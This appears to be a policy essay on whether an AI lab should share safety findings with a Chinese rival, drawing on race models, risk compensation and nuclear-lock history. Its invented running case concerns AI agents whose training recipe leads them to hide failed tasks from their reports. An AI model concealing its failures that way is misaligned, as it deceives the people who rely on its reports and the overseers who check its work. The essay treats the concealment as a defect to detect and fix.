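In the hidden-failure case, the laboratory should send the Chinese company the warning and the test now, so that the company can check the claim itself and still have most of the six weeks to retrain its agents. If the company publishes the faulty model anyway, the laboratory should alert the hosting platform and the largest cloud companies that run it. It should also make the warning public the same day, so that businesses using the model in the United States or China can start checking their agents' reports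 right away.

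## Which safety findings would also strengthen a rival's AI?

The warning and the test give the Chinese company a reason to delay its release, but they may also help it build a better product, since customers prefer an agent that admits when a job has gone wrong. When a side effect of safety work is to make an AI system more capable, the gain is called a capability externality. A large enough gain could outweigh the duty to warn, because the laboratory would be strengthening a company in an adversary state. The gain varies greatly between findings.

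### How safety work makes models more useful

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Developers use RLHF to discourage abusive and dangerous answers. But people also prefer correct, clear answers, so the same process helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions.

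In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) think many methods for making AI do what its developers want would also strengthen a rival's AI, because a system that nobody can steer is of little use to anyone, including criminals and dictators. Their claim concerns future AI that outperforms people at virtually every mental task, and they accept that it is speculative.

Safety tests can help a rival because it can also use them to train its models. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can help with cyberattacks. A developer that wanted its model to be better at this could train it on the same exercises until its score rose.

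Testers' methods may help a rival more than their test questions would. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own systems. One such technique is telling a model to "think step by step", which raised models' scores on many tasks. Some developers have since added this to the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

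Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, can help a rival in a less direct way. RAND notes that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs need less computing power, though they are no safer. The savings matter to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

One such design is H3, a type of language model from 2022. Most language models compare each word in a text with the others, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. H3 replaces most of that work with a method whose computation grows much more slowly as the text gets longer. Its creators drew on Anthropic's research into "induction heads", parts of a model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it, to decide what the replacement had to be able to do. There was little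 sign at the time that interpretability research had improved the strongest models, though a single important discovery would be enough to matter.

### Honesty training and censorship

Methods for controlling AI models work regardless of what the developer wants the models to do. RAND observes that developers can use RLHF to train a model to favour either freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) examine this problem at each of the three stages where developers shape a model.

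Developers filter the data before training, and a keyword search that removes documents about biological weapons can just as easily remove documents about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese companies already build keyword lists for political filtering. After the main training, developers teach the model which requests to refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Party. Once the model is in use, separate filters check what it writes. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

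Ball and Hackemann also give American examples, including Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok moved towards Musk's political views, apparently because xAI had changed the chatbot's hidden instructions.

Most of the Chinese examples date from 2023 and 2024, so Chinese companies could evidently censor their models without help from an American laboratory. Sharing another crude filter would change little. A technique would help them more if it did something existing tools can't, such as removing one subject from a model while leaving the rest intact.

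Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that robustness research may be an exception, because it makes a model's behaviour more stable without choosing what that behaviour is. A robust model keeps to its training even when someone tries to trick it. But some people in censored countries want to trick their models. Ball and Hackemann describe a view that jailbreaks are like VPNs, which people use to get around internet blocks, and that a perfect defence against jailbreaks would remove this way around censorship. They do not agree that alignment research should therefore stop, because unaligned models can also do serious harm.

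None of this is much of an argument against warnings, because a censor who learns that a training recipe produces agents that hide their failures gains no new means of control.

### Do more capable models score as safer?

If safety and capability always rose together, a laboratory could hardly share one without the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely they were linked in the models of the time. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and arranged them in a grid, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they looked for the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. The list of weights is called the first principal component, or PC₁. Model *i*'s capability score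 is the sum of its test results, each multiplied by its weight:

capability scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then checked whether ranking the models by capability gave the same order as ranking them by each safety test. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse, and one near zero means little connection.

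| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
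| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general ability. They worried about "safetywashing", in which a company builds a stronger model and advertises the higher scores as progress on safety.

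The top of this table shouldn't be treated as a list of research to keep from rivals. Stronger models may avoid more misconceptions, but that doesn't mean every method for reducing misconceptions makes a model stronger. Taller children read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child taller. To find out whether a technique strengthens a model, a laboratory has to compare the same model's abilities with and without it. The researchers who filtered biological-weapons text out of their training data did this and saw no change in unrelated abilities.

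The correlations are more useful for predicting how much safety a rival would gain. If a fault tends to disappear as models improve, the rival's models will probably lose it soon without help. If it gets worse, as sycophancy did, advice about it will stay useful for longer. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

The models in that study are now very old, and later work has mostly found a weaker connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had counted the same leaderboard as a test of alignment, so researchers disagree about whether some tests measure capability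 or alignment.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the link between a model's general knowledge and its score on a safety test can depend on how the test is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. Models with more general knowledge did better when safe and unsafe records counted equally (a correlation of 0.71). When the score counted only harmless records correctly identified as harmless, knowledge made little difference (0.16). More knowledgeable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

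Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. They found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across eighteen models.

The question is hard to answer partly because "safety" covers many different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that those labelled with the same capability tended to rank models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. Even among the newest models, higher capability scores don't always come with higher safety scores. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

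There is therefore no general rule that a safer model is a stronger one, and a laboratory has to examine each finding separately.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to do that. They are a large group from universities and research organisations, including Oxford, Stanford and RAND, and Yoshua Bengio is among them. They ask what could go wrong if rival states worked together on technical AI safety, and name four risks:

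- The work could advance the global frontier, meaning what the best AI anywhere can do. A state that wanted to be the only one to benefit would object to this.
- It could advance the rival in particular, narrowing the leader's advantage.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know how that infrastructure works.
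- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge four kinds of cooperation by these risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Enables harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
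| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the two easier areas because it mostly confirms what a developer has already said, which does little to improve the system. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

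Working with a rival on verification tools still carries some risk. Designing a check that runs on a computer chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count processors may also notice how its owners guard it. A partner could also build in a secret flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

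Protocols, the other easier area, are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who must be told about one. Countries can usually write them using knowledge they all already have, without revealing secrets or giving others access to their AI systems. The main danger is that governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour themselves.

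Shared infrastructure is a harder case because it has many uses. Computers bought for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although the partners would be more likely to notice than if the rival had used its own machines. Software for running tests is less worrying, and the UK's AI Security Institute already publishes one such package, Inspect.

The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it measures. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about biological weapons, while a test for biased answers doesn't. Joint testing adds another risk if one side has to give the other access to its models. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals need to take more care with infrastructure and evaluations, not that they should avoid these areas.

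The ratings are the group's own judgements and cover only risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to future research. This seriously limits the ratings' usefulness for deciding what to share, because the safest kinds of cooperation can be safe because they pass on so little. Protocols score best since they record what everyone already knows, but writing down common knowledge would not have told the Chinese company that its agents hide failures. Cooperation with a moderate risk and a large benefit could easily be the better choice.

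Most of the risks are also smaller when a laboratory only sends a message. The recipient gets no access to the sender's computers, so it cannot plant a backdoor in them. If the sender is already at the global frontier, the message also doesn't directly advance that frontier, because the sender already has the knowledge.

### Would Chinese researchers find it anyway?

RAND is more cautious. It wants American officials and experts to talk to their Chinese counterparts about AI safety, partly because later cooperation may depend on relationships formed now, as it did when the United States shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. But it suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause alarm.

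RAND thinks such talks would be less likely to speed up Chinese AI, even if better safety practices might also encourage bolder use. It adds that the United States might learn something from the talks. In January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

This rule is sensible for diplomats, who may not be able to tell which technical details are valuable, but it fits the hidden-failure case poorly. A warning about a training recipe is technical, yet it contains almost nothing that would help anyone build a stronger model. An incident report sounds less technical but could describe a successful cyberattack in enough detail for someone to repeat it.

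An obvious objection to withholding findings is that Chinese researchers are very capable and will discover most of them on their own. There is good evidence that they are capable. A team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia introduced deep residual networks in 2015, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing the field. They also report that, since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have collaborated with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country. Such researchers could probably find some important techniques without American help.

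RAND accepts that this is partly true, but replies that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress became much faster. If progress doubled in speed, for example, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead does now.

But a delay of a few months also matters to the people a safety finding would protect. Suppose Chinese researchers would discover a technique on their own in four months. Sharing it today gives their companies any added capability, and their users the protection, four months sooner. If they would discover it next week, sharing it does little harm and little good. So the prospect of rediscovery makes the decision less important but doesn't show whether to share.

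The decision depends on how the two effects compare during those months. A more efficient model design from interpretability research might give a rival four months of cheaper training and protect nobody, so a laboratory would have good reason to keep it secret. In the hidden-failure case, the Chinese company is six weeks from an irreversible release, and if it took four months to find the fault without a warning, it would find it more than two months after the release.

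### Sorting the hidden-failure findings

In this invented case, the American laboratory has a warning, a test, a fix and the internal evidence. The ratings below are rough judgements of the four risks for each item, with the laboratory's trade secrets counted as sensitive information.

| Finding | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Enables harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
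| Warning | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Test | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal |
| Fix | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Internal evidence | Minimal to moderate | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate |

The warning reveals that the laboratory has trained agents with the recipe and found a problem. It will probably lead the Chinese company to improve its product, but mainly by correcting a defect the company didn't know about. Its agents would then tell the truth, and that is the improvement an American competitor would be objecting to.

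Unlike a test of hacking skill, the test's two hundred tasks don't teach an agent to do anything dangerous. The company could train an agent on the tasks and would then have a more reliable product to sell. A dishonest developer could reverse the scoring to reward agents for concealment, but the faulty recipe already produces concealment.

A more likely problem is that the company trains its agents on those two hundred tasks until they admit the planted failures but still hide others. To test for this, the laboratory could send 150 tasks and keep 50 back. If the agents admitted nearly every failure in the first group and far fewer in the second, the fix would not have worked.

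The fix is more likely to make the agents better at their jobs. The independent log lets the AI reviewer grade work more accurately, and training on those grades may lead the agent to finish more tasks as well as report them honestly. The laboratory can measure this by training two copies of the same agent, one with the old reward and one with the fix. Suppose the first completes 70% of ordinary tasks and omits 30% of its failures from its reports, while the second completes 72% and omits 3%. The fix would then have cut the omission rate by nine-tenths while improving ability only slightly, so the laboratory should share it.

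If the second agent completed 90% of the tasks, the laboratory would have discovered a major improvement in training. It would have to weigh that gain before sending the fix to a company in an adversary state. It should also consider how much of the gain the company could get without being told the fix. An engineer who read the warning would probably think within days to show the reviewer the log, so withholding the fix might protect very little.

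The fix could also help a government monitor the agent's users, since the agent would leave nothing out of its reports. The added danger is modest, because a government with access to the independent log could read that instead.

The internal evidence is the only one of the four items that the laboratory has strong reason to keep secret. The training logs and exact reward formula could help a competitor with many things besides honest reporting. The comparisons across models of different sizes might show which methods are worth spending more on. The transcripts could also expose weaknesses in the laboratory's computer systems.

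Anthropic drew a similar line when outside evaluators assessed how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let the evaluators publish their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers were given a description of what was missing but couldn't check that evidence themselves.

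The Chinese company would be in a better position than those readers, because it could run the test on its own agents. If it still suspected a trick, the laboratory could show the evidence to an outside evaluator that both companies trusted, which could then tell the Chinese company whether the warning was sound.

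## Could better safety methods lead a rival to take more risk?

A fix might change how the Chinese company uses its agents even if it adds nothing to what they can do. Once the agents report their failures honestly, managers may trust them with bank transfers as well as payroll files, or sell them to ten times as many businesses. Economists call this risk compensation, which means behaving less cautiously because a protective measure has made an activity safer. Risk compensation is also how the weak safeguard in the earlier example causes harm, by tempting a company to publish a dangerous model.

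### Seat belts and pedestrians

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features, including seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman looked for the expected reduction in deaths and found none, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks.

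Other researchers got different results. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several studies had found far fewer deaths among car occupants thanks to seat belts and the new designs. Peltzman had claimed that extra deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, cancelled out that gain. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, re-examined how deaths had changed over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger.

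So drivers probably offset some of the safety benefit by taking more risk, but nowhere near all of it. AI companies may be able to offset more. Traffic and police keep a driver with a seat belt from going much faster, but a company can give its agent to a thousand new customers in a week.

### How a partial fix can backfire

A simple model shows when compensation would be large. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

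Suppose a developer chooses how widely to deploy an agent, and call the extent of deployment *d*. Each unit of deployment earns the developer *B*. Each unit also has a probability *h*, the hazard rate, of causing a serious accident that would cost the developer *L* in lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own country. Expansion gets harder as it goes on, which adds a cost of *cd*²/2. The developer's expected payoff is

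*Bd* − *Lhd* − *cd*²/2.

One more unit of deployment brings in *B* − *Lh* and adds *cd* to the cost of expansion. The developer therefore expands until the two are equal:

*d* = (*B* − *Lh*)/*c*.

The total risk is the hazard rate multiplied by deployment:

*hd* = *h*(*B* − *Lh*)/*c*.

This risk is zero when *h* is zero, because nothing can go wrong, and when *h* reaches *B*/*L*, because the developer then finds the agent too dangerous to deploy. It peaks halfway between, at *h* = *B*/(2*L*). Making a very dangerous agent somewhat safer can therefore raise the risk.

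The table sets *B* at 10 and *c* at 1, and compares a developer that would suffer badly from an accident (*L* = 100) with one that would suffer much less (*L* = 20).

| Hazard rate | Deployment, *L* = 100 | Total risk, *L* = 100 | Deployment, *L* = 20 | Total risk, *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2 | 16% | 8.4 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 25% | 9 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 9% | 9.8 | 10% |

When a safety fix lowers the hazard rate from 0.08 to 0.05, the fearful developer more than doubles its deployment, and its total risk rises from 16% to 25%. The fix would have to cut the hazard rate by more than three-quarters, to below 0.02, to bring that risk under 16%. The less fearful developer was already deploying almost as widely as it would deploy a perfectly safe agent, so it has little room to expand, and the same fix lowers its risk from 67% to 45%.

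A partial fix is therefore most likely to backfire with a developer that fears the harm, and least likely with one that ignores it. This is reassuring because, in the earlier calculation about four developers, the careless one had the most risk to remove. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition with the political scientist Robert Trager, similarly concludes that companies that care little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as is practical. Such companies couldn't use a safety improvement to push it further.

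It is hard to say how many developers are holding back out of fear. A reader commenting on the essay *Notes on risk compensation* argues that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers achieve much less than they could because they worry about safety. The commenter saw no such restraint at the time and thought it might never come, in which case safety work is simply good. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that some developers now show a little restraint.

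Developers in the model also respond unusually strongly to safety improvements. Cutting the hazard rate from 0.08 to 0.05 raises total risk only if deployment grows by more than 60%, and a company with a fixed budget or few potential customers may be unable to expand that much. Modeling Cooperation expects competition to cancel some or all of the benefit of many safety improvements, but thinks an improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice.

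Even a higher total isn't always worse. In the table, each unit the fearful developer deploys becomes safer, and the total rises only because it deploys more of them. If the accident is a lost payroll file, existing customers are better off, and new ones accept a smaller risk in return for a useful product. If the accident is a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, people who never used the agent bear the extra risk, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, so risk compensation is a much stronger objection to sharing in that case.

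### What race models find about sharing

The developer in this model has no competitors. A company in a race also has to consider what happens if someone else wins, and several economists and political scientists have modelled how that affects safety.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a competitor's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

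Surprisingly, teams that know more about each other's capabilities can face a higher risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is just behind has a reason to skimp on safety, and the leader then has to skimp too.

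Halving the enmity between teams (*e*) reduces the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to lower enmity, but they don't model how well that would work. Sharing could therefore reduce the risk by building trust or increase it by showing the teams how close the race is.

In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If luck matters a good deal, revealing capabilities tends to make the race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind stops gambling. If a small lead almost guarantees victory and enmity is high, revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

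Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. It discovered the mistake in 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

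In both models, the players learn about capability rather than safety findings. A warning reveals little about capability, and Chinese companies can already see from public test scores roughly how far behind they are. A laboratory that found a fault in an unreleased AI model could send the warning without saying how capable that model was.

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models risk compensation in a race between two states to deploy a dangerous technology, which they understand better as time passes. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. Both would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

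In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both states always deploy the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per deployment. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, both wait, and if the one behind catches up, they deploy only a cautious version. Researchers who cut this risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh similarly found in 2026 that two firms keep racing forever if the risk of a common disaster is low, but not if it is high.

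When Stafford and colleagues double the enmity to 0.6, the states tolerate more danger before they hold back, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. This is a problem for the policy of sharing safety techniques with allies but not adversaries, because friendly rivals are more cautious to begin with and so have more room to increase their risk-taking. But enmity in the model means how bad losing is compared with a disaster. A Chinese company whose managers are terrified of a disaster could still respond to a partial fix by taking more risk, even if the two governments are hostile to each other.

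The working paper also questions the assumption that helping a rival catch up always adds danger. A state that is behind may gamble if enmity is high and it has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology. Catching up can make it more careful, because it can then compete without cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that human participants made less safe choices when they were losing. But a state too weak to bother racing may become reckless as it catches up, and Stafford and colleagues warn against applying the result too generally.

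In some cases, they advise scientists to delay sharing a safety advance until it can make a powerful weapon much less dangerous, or to work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose that one instead. They add that they don't mean sharing is always harmful. Some Americans similarly worried that coded nuclear locks might let Soviet or Pakistani forces keep their weapons closer to readiness.

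A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race towards an AI breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. New technologies sometimes cause accidents that hurt both sides. The leader offers to hand over an older, already tested discovery each time it makes a new one, provided the laggard does no research of its own. Under this deal, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets free technology, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is trying out new designs. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

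When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing works, because a laggard that takes cash keeps falling behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to be a threat. The deal can sometimes survive even if one side can't check whether the other is cheating.

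Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. A similar bargain would be hard to strike in AI today, because Chinese companies would have to stop competing at the frontier when they are only a few months behind it. The bargain also depends on the leader being free to stop sharing. A laboratory that owes people a warning can't withhold it to win concessions, but it could bargain with discoveries it doesn't owe anyone.

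None of these four models measures how real AI developers react to a safety finding. The hazards, rewards and levels of enmity are all assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* makes the technology safer for both sides at once, so it doesn't examine one side's decision to send a technique to the other. *The IAEA Solution* leaves out spending on safety. The players in all four models also know how dangerous their choices are, while a warning is meant to inform a developer that doesn't know, like the Chinese company in the hidden-failure case.

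### Why a bare warning should make a rival more careful

A remedy lowers the hazard, which gives a developer a reason to deploy more widely. A warning raises the developer's estimate of the hazard without changing the hazard itself, so it is a reason to deploy less widely. Suppose, in the deployment model, that the fearful developer (*L* = 100) believes its agent's hazard rate is 0.01 when it is really 0.08. The developer chooses how widely to deploy based on its estimate, but the total risk depends on the true rate.

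| What the developer receives | Hazard rate it believes | True hazard rate | Deployment | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9 | 72% |
| A warning | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 | 16% |
| A warning and a weak fix | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 25% |
| A warning and a weak fix that it thinks is strong | 0.01 | 0.05 | 9 | 45% |
| A warning and a strong fix | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9 | 9% |

The warning alone removes more than three-quarters of the risk. Adding a weak fix brings some of that risk back, and overconfidence in the fix brings back more, but the risk in every row with a warning is still far lower than with no warning. The developer may also use the warning to make a weak fix of its own, which would have the same effect as receiving one.

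Warnings do much less when a developer cares little about the harm. With *L* = 20, the same warning lowers the risk only from 78% to 67%. If *L* were zero, the warning would change nothing, but a fix would still cut the risk in proportion if the developer were willing to install it. So warnings are most needed by careful developers. Careless developers most need the fix, but they are less likely to install it.

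A warning could still lead a rival to take more risk in a few situations. If the rival was already worried about all its agents, learning that the fault affects only one training recipe would reassure it about agents trained in other ways. That isn't necessarily bad, since its fears about those agents may have been exaggerated. A warning could also lead a company to postpone a release, fall behind and then cut corners to catch up. The American laboratory can reduce this danger by also warning the startup and the French competitor, so that everyone who used the recipe has to make the same repair.

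It would also help if the laboratory visibly held back its own agents until it had fixed them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. A warning would be easier to believe from a company that had delayed its own product.

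Withholding a fix to keep a rival frightened is harder to justify. The laboratory has no duty to send a fix that would increase the danger to the people at risk. But to withhold one for that reason, it would need good evidence that this particular hazard was holding the rival back, and that the fix would lead the rival to expand enough to add more risk than the fix removed. Waiting for a better fix is also risky when the rival might release the faulty version in the meantime.

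In the hidden-failure case, the warning should make the Chinese company cautious, and a cautious developer might cancel out the benefit of a weak fix by deploying more widely. The laboratory's fix looks strong enough to avoid this. In the earlier example, it cut hidden failures by nine-tenths. If the hazard rate fell by the same proportion, from 0.08 to 0.008, the company would deploy its agents 4.6 times as widely as after the warning alone, but the total risk would still drop from 16% to about 7%. Before it expands, the company can use the laboratory's test to measure how often its agents still hide a failure.

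## What happened when the United States weighed sharing nuclear safeguards?

In the early 1960s, American engineers developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States had a selfish reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that killed millions of Americans. But a rival with better control over its weapons might take more risks with them, and explaining an advanced lock could reveal how the weapon around it worked. An American laboratory deciding what to tell a Chinese company about AI has much the same worries.

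Over the next four decades, American officials had to decide whether to share nuclear safeguards with four countries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares their decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Country | Period | Technology in question | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The basic idea of a coded lock | Shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices, which China requested repeatedly | Withheld them |
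| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld them, but gave about $100 million of simpler help |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security techniques | Shared them |

Ding argues that a simple idea can pass between governments that don't trust each other, while a complex device usually can't. Sharing the idea reveals little, and the recipient can work out the rest alone. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Engineers from the two countries have to discuss how the device would fit the recipient's weapons, which can expose weaknesses on both sides. American and Russian weapons scientists had built enough of a relationship to do this in the 1990s. The Americans had much weaker ties with their Chinese and Pakistani counterparts.

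### A public idea for the Soviet Union

The United States had little to give the Soviet Union except the idea, because it was only starting to fit the locks itself. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held the weapons. He still needed extra money from Congress.

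In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. A Soviet engineer who read it would have learned that a weapon could stay inert until someone far away supplied a code. The speech didn't explain how the American locks worked, but Soviet designers didn't need to know that, because they could design locks for their own weapons. They also had no reason to fear that the Americans had hidden something inside locks the Soviets built themselves.

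It is hard to know whether the hint ever prevented a launch, or whether Soviet engineers would have had the same idea anyway. But it revealed so little that even a small chance of preventing a nuclear war was a good reason to offer it.

Ding finds that cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs needed little technical contact. RAND credits the cooperation's success to "a history of prior engagement", which is partly why RAND favours talks with Chinese AI experts now, but that explanation fits Russia after 1994 much better. The difference matters to a laboratory that has never dealt with the Chinese company in the hidden-failure case. Six weeks would probably be too short to build a relationship, but the laboratory can send a simple warning without one.

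### China asks for locks

China wanted more than an idea, and it first asked for help with PALs well before the period that Ding studies. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that his predecessor Harold Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, in 1982. Agnew, who had left government work and was running a company, brought home the Chinese request. The Department of Energy refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

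The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason to refuse to share safeguards with China. The treaty forbids countries to help states without nuclear weapons make them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China exploded a nuclear device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff.

Contacts between the laboratories grew after that. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that China seemed to rely on careful handling to keep its weapons safe, because the designs offered little protection. An accident that set off a weapon's ordinary explosives at a single point might cause a nuclear blast. The weapons also apparently lacked "insensitive" explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. Chinese scientists told Hecker they were interested in working on weapon safety, and he recommended it as one of four subjects to start with.

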